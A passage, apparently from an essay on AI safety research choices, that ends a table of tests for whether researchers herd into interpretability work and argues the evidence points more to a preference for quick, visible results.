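| Does the effort match what experts recommend? | One survey and insiders' opinions | A mild mismatch, which is weak evidence of herding |
| Did researchers override their own early results? | None | The test cannot be run |

Only the last test directly checks for herding as defined, and it's probably too late to run it on people who chose interpretability years ago. The available evidence fits a different explanation at least as well. Many people seem to have chosen interpretability because they could start quickly and see results, which is neither herding nor healthy consolidation. Training programmes could collect better evidence by asking future applicants which topic they consider most valuable, what their own experiments suggest, and which topic they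 think most other applicants will choose.
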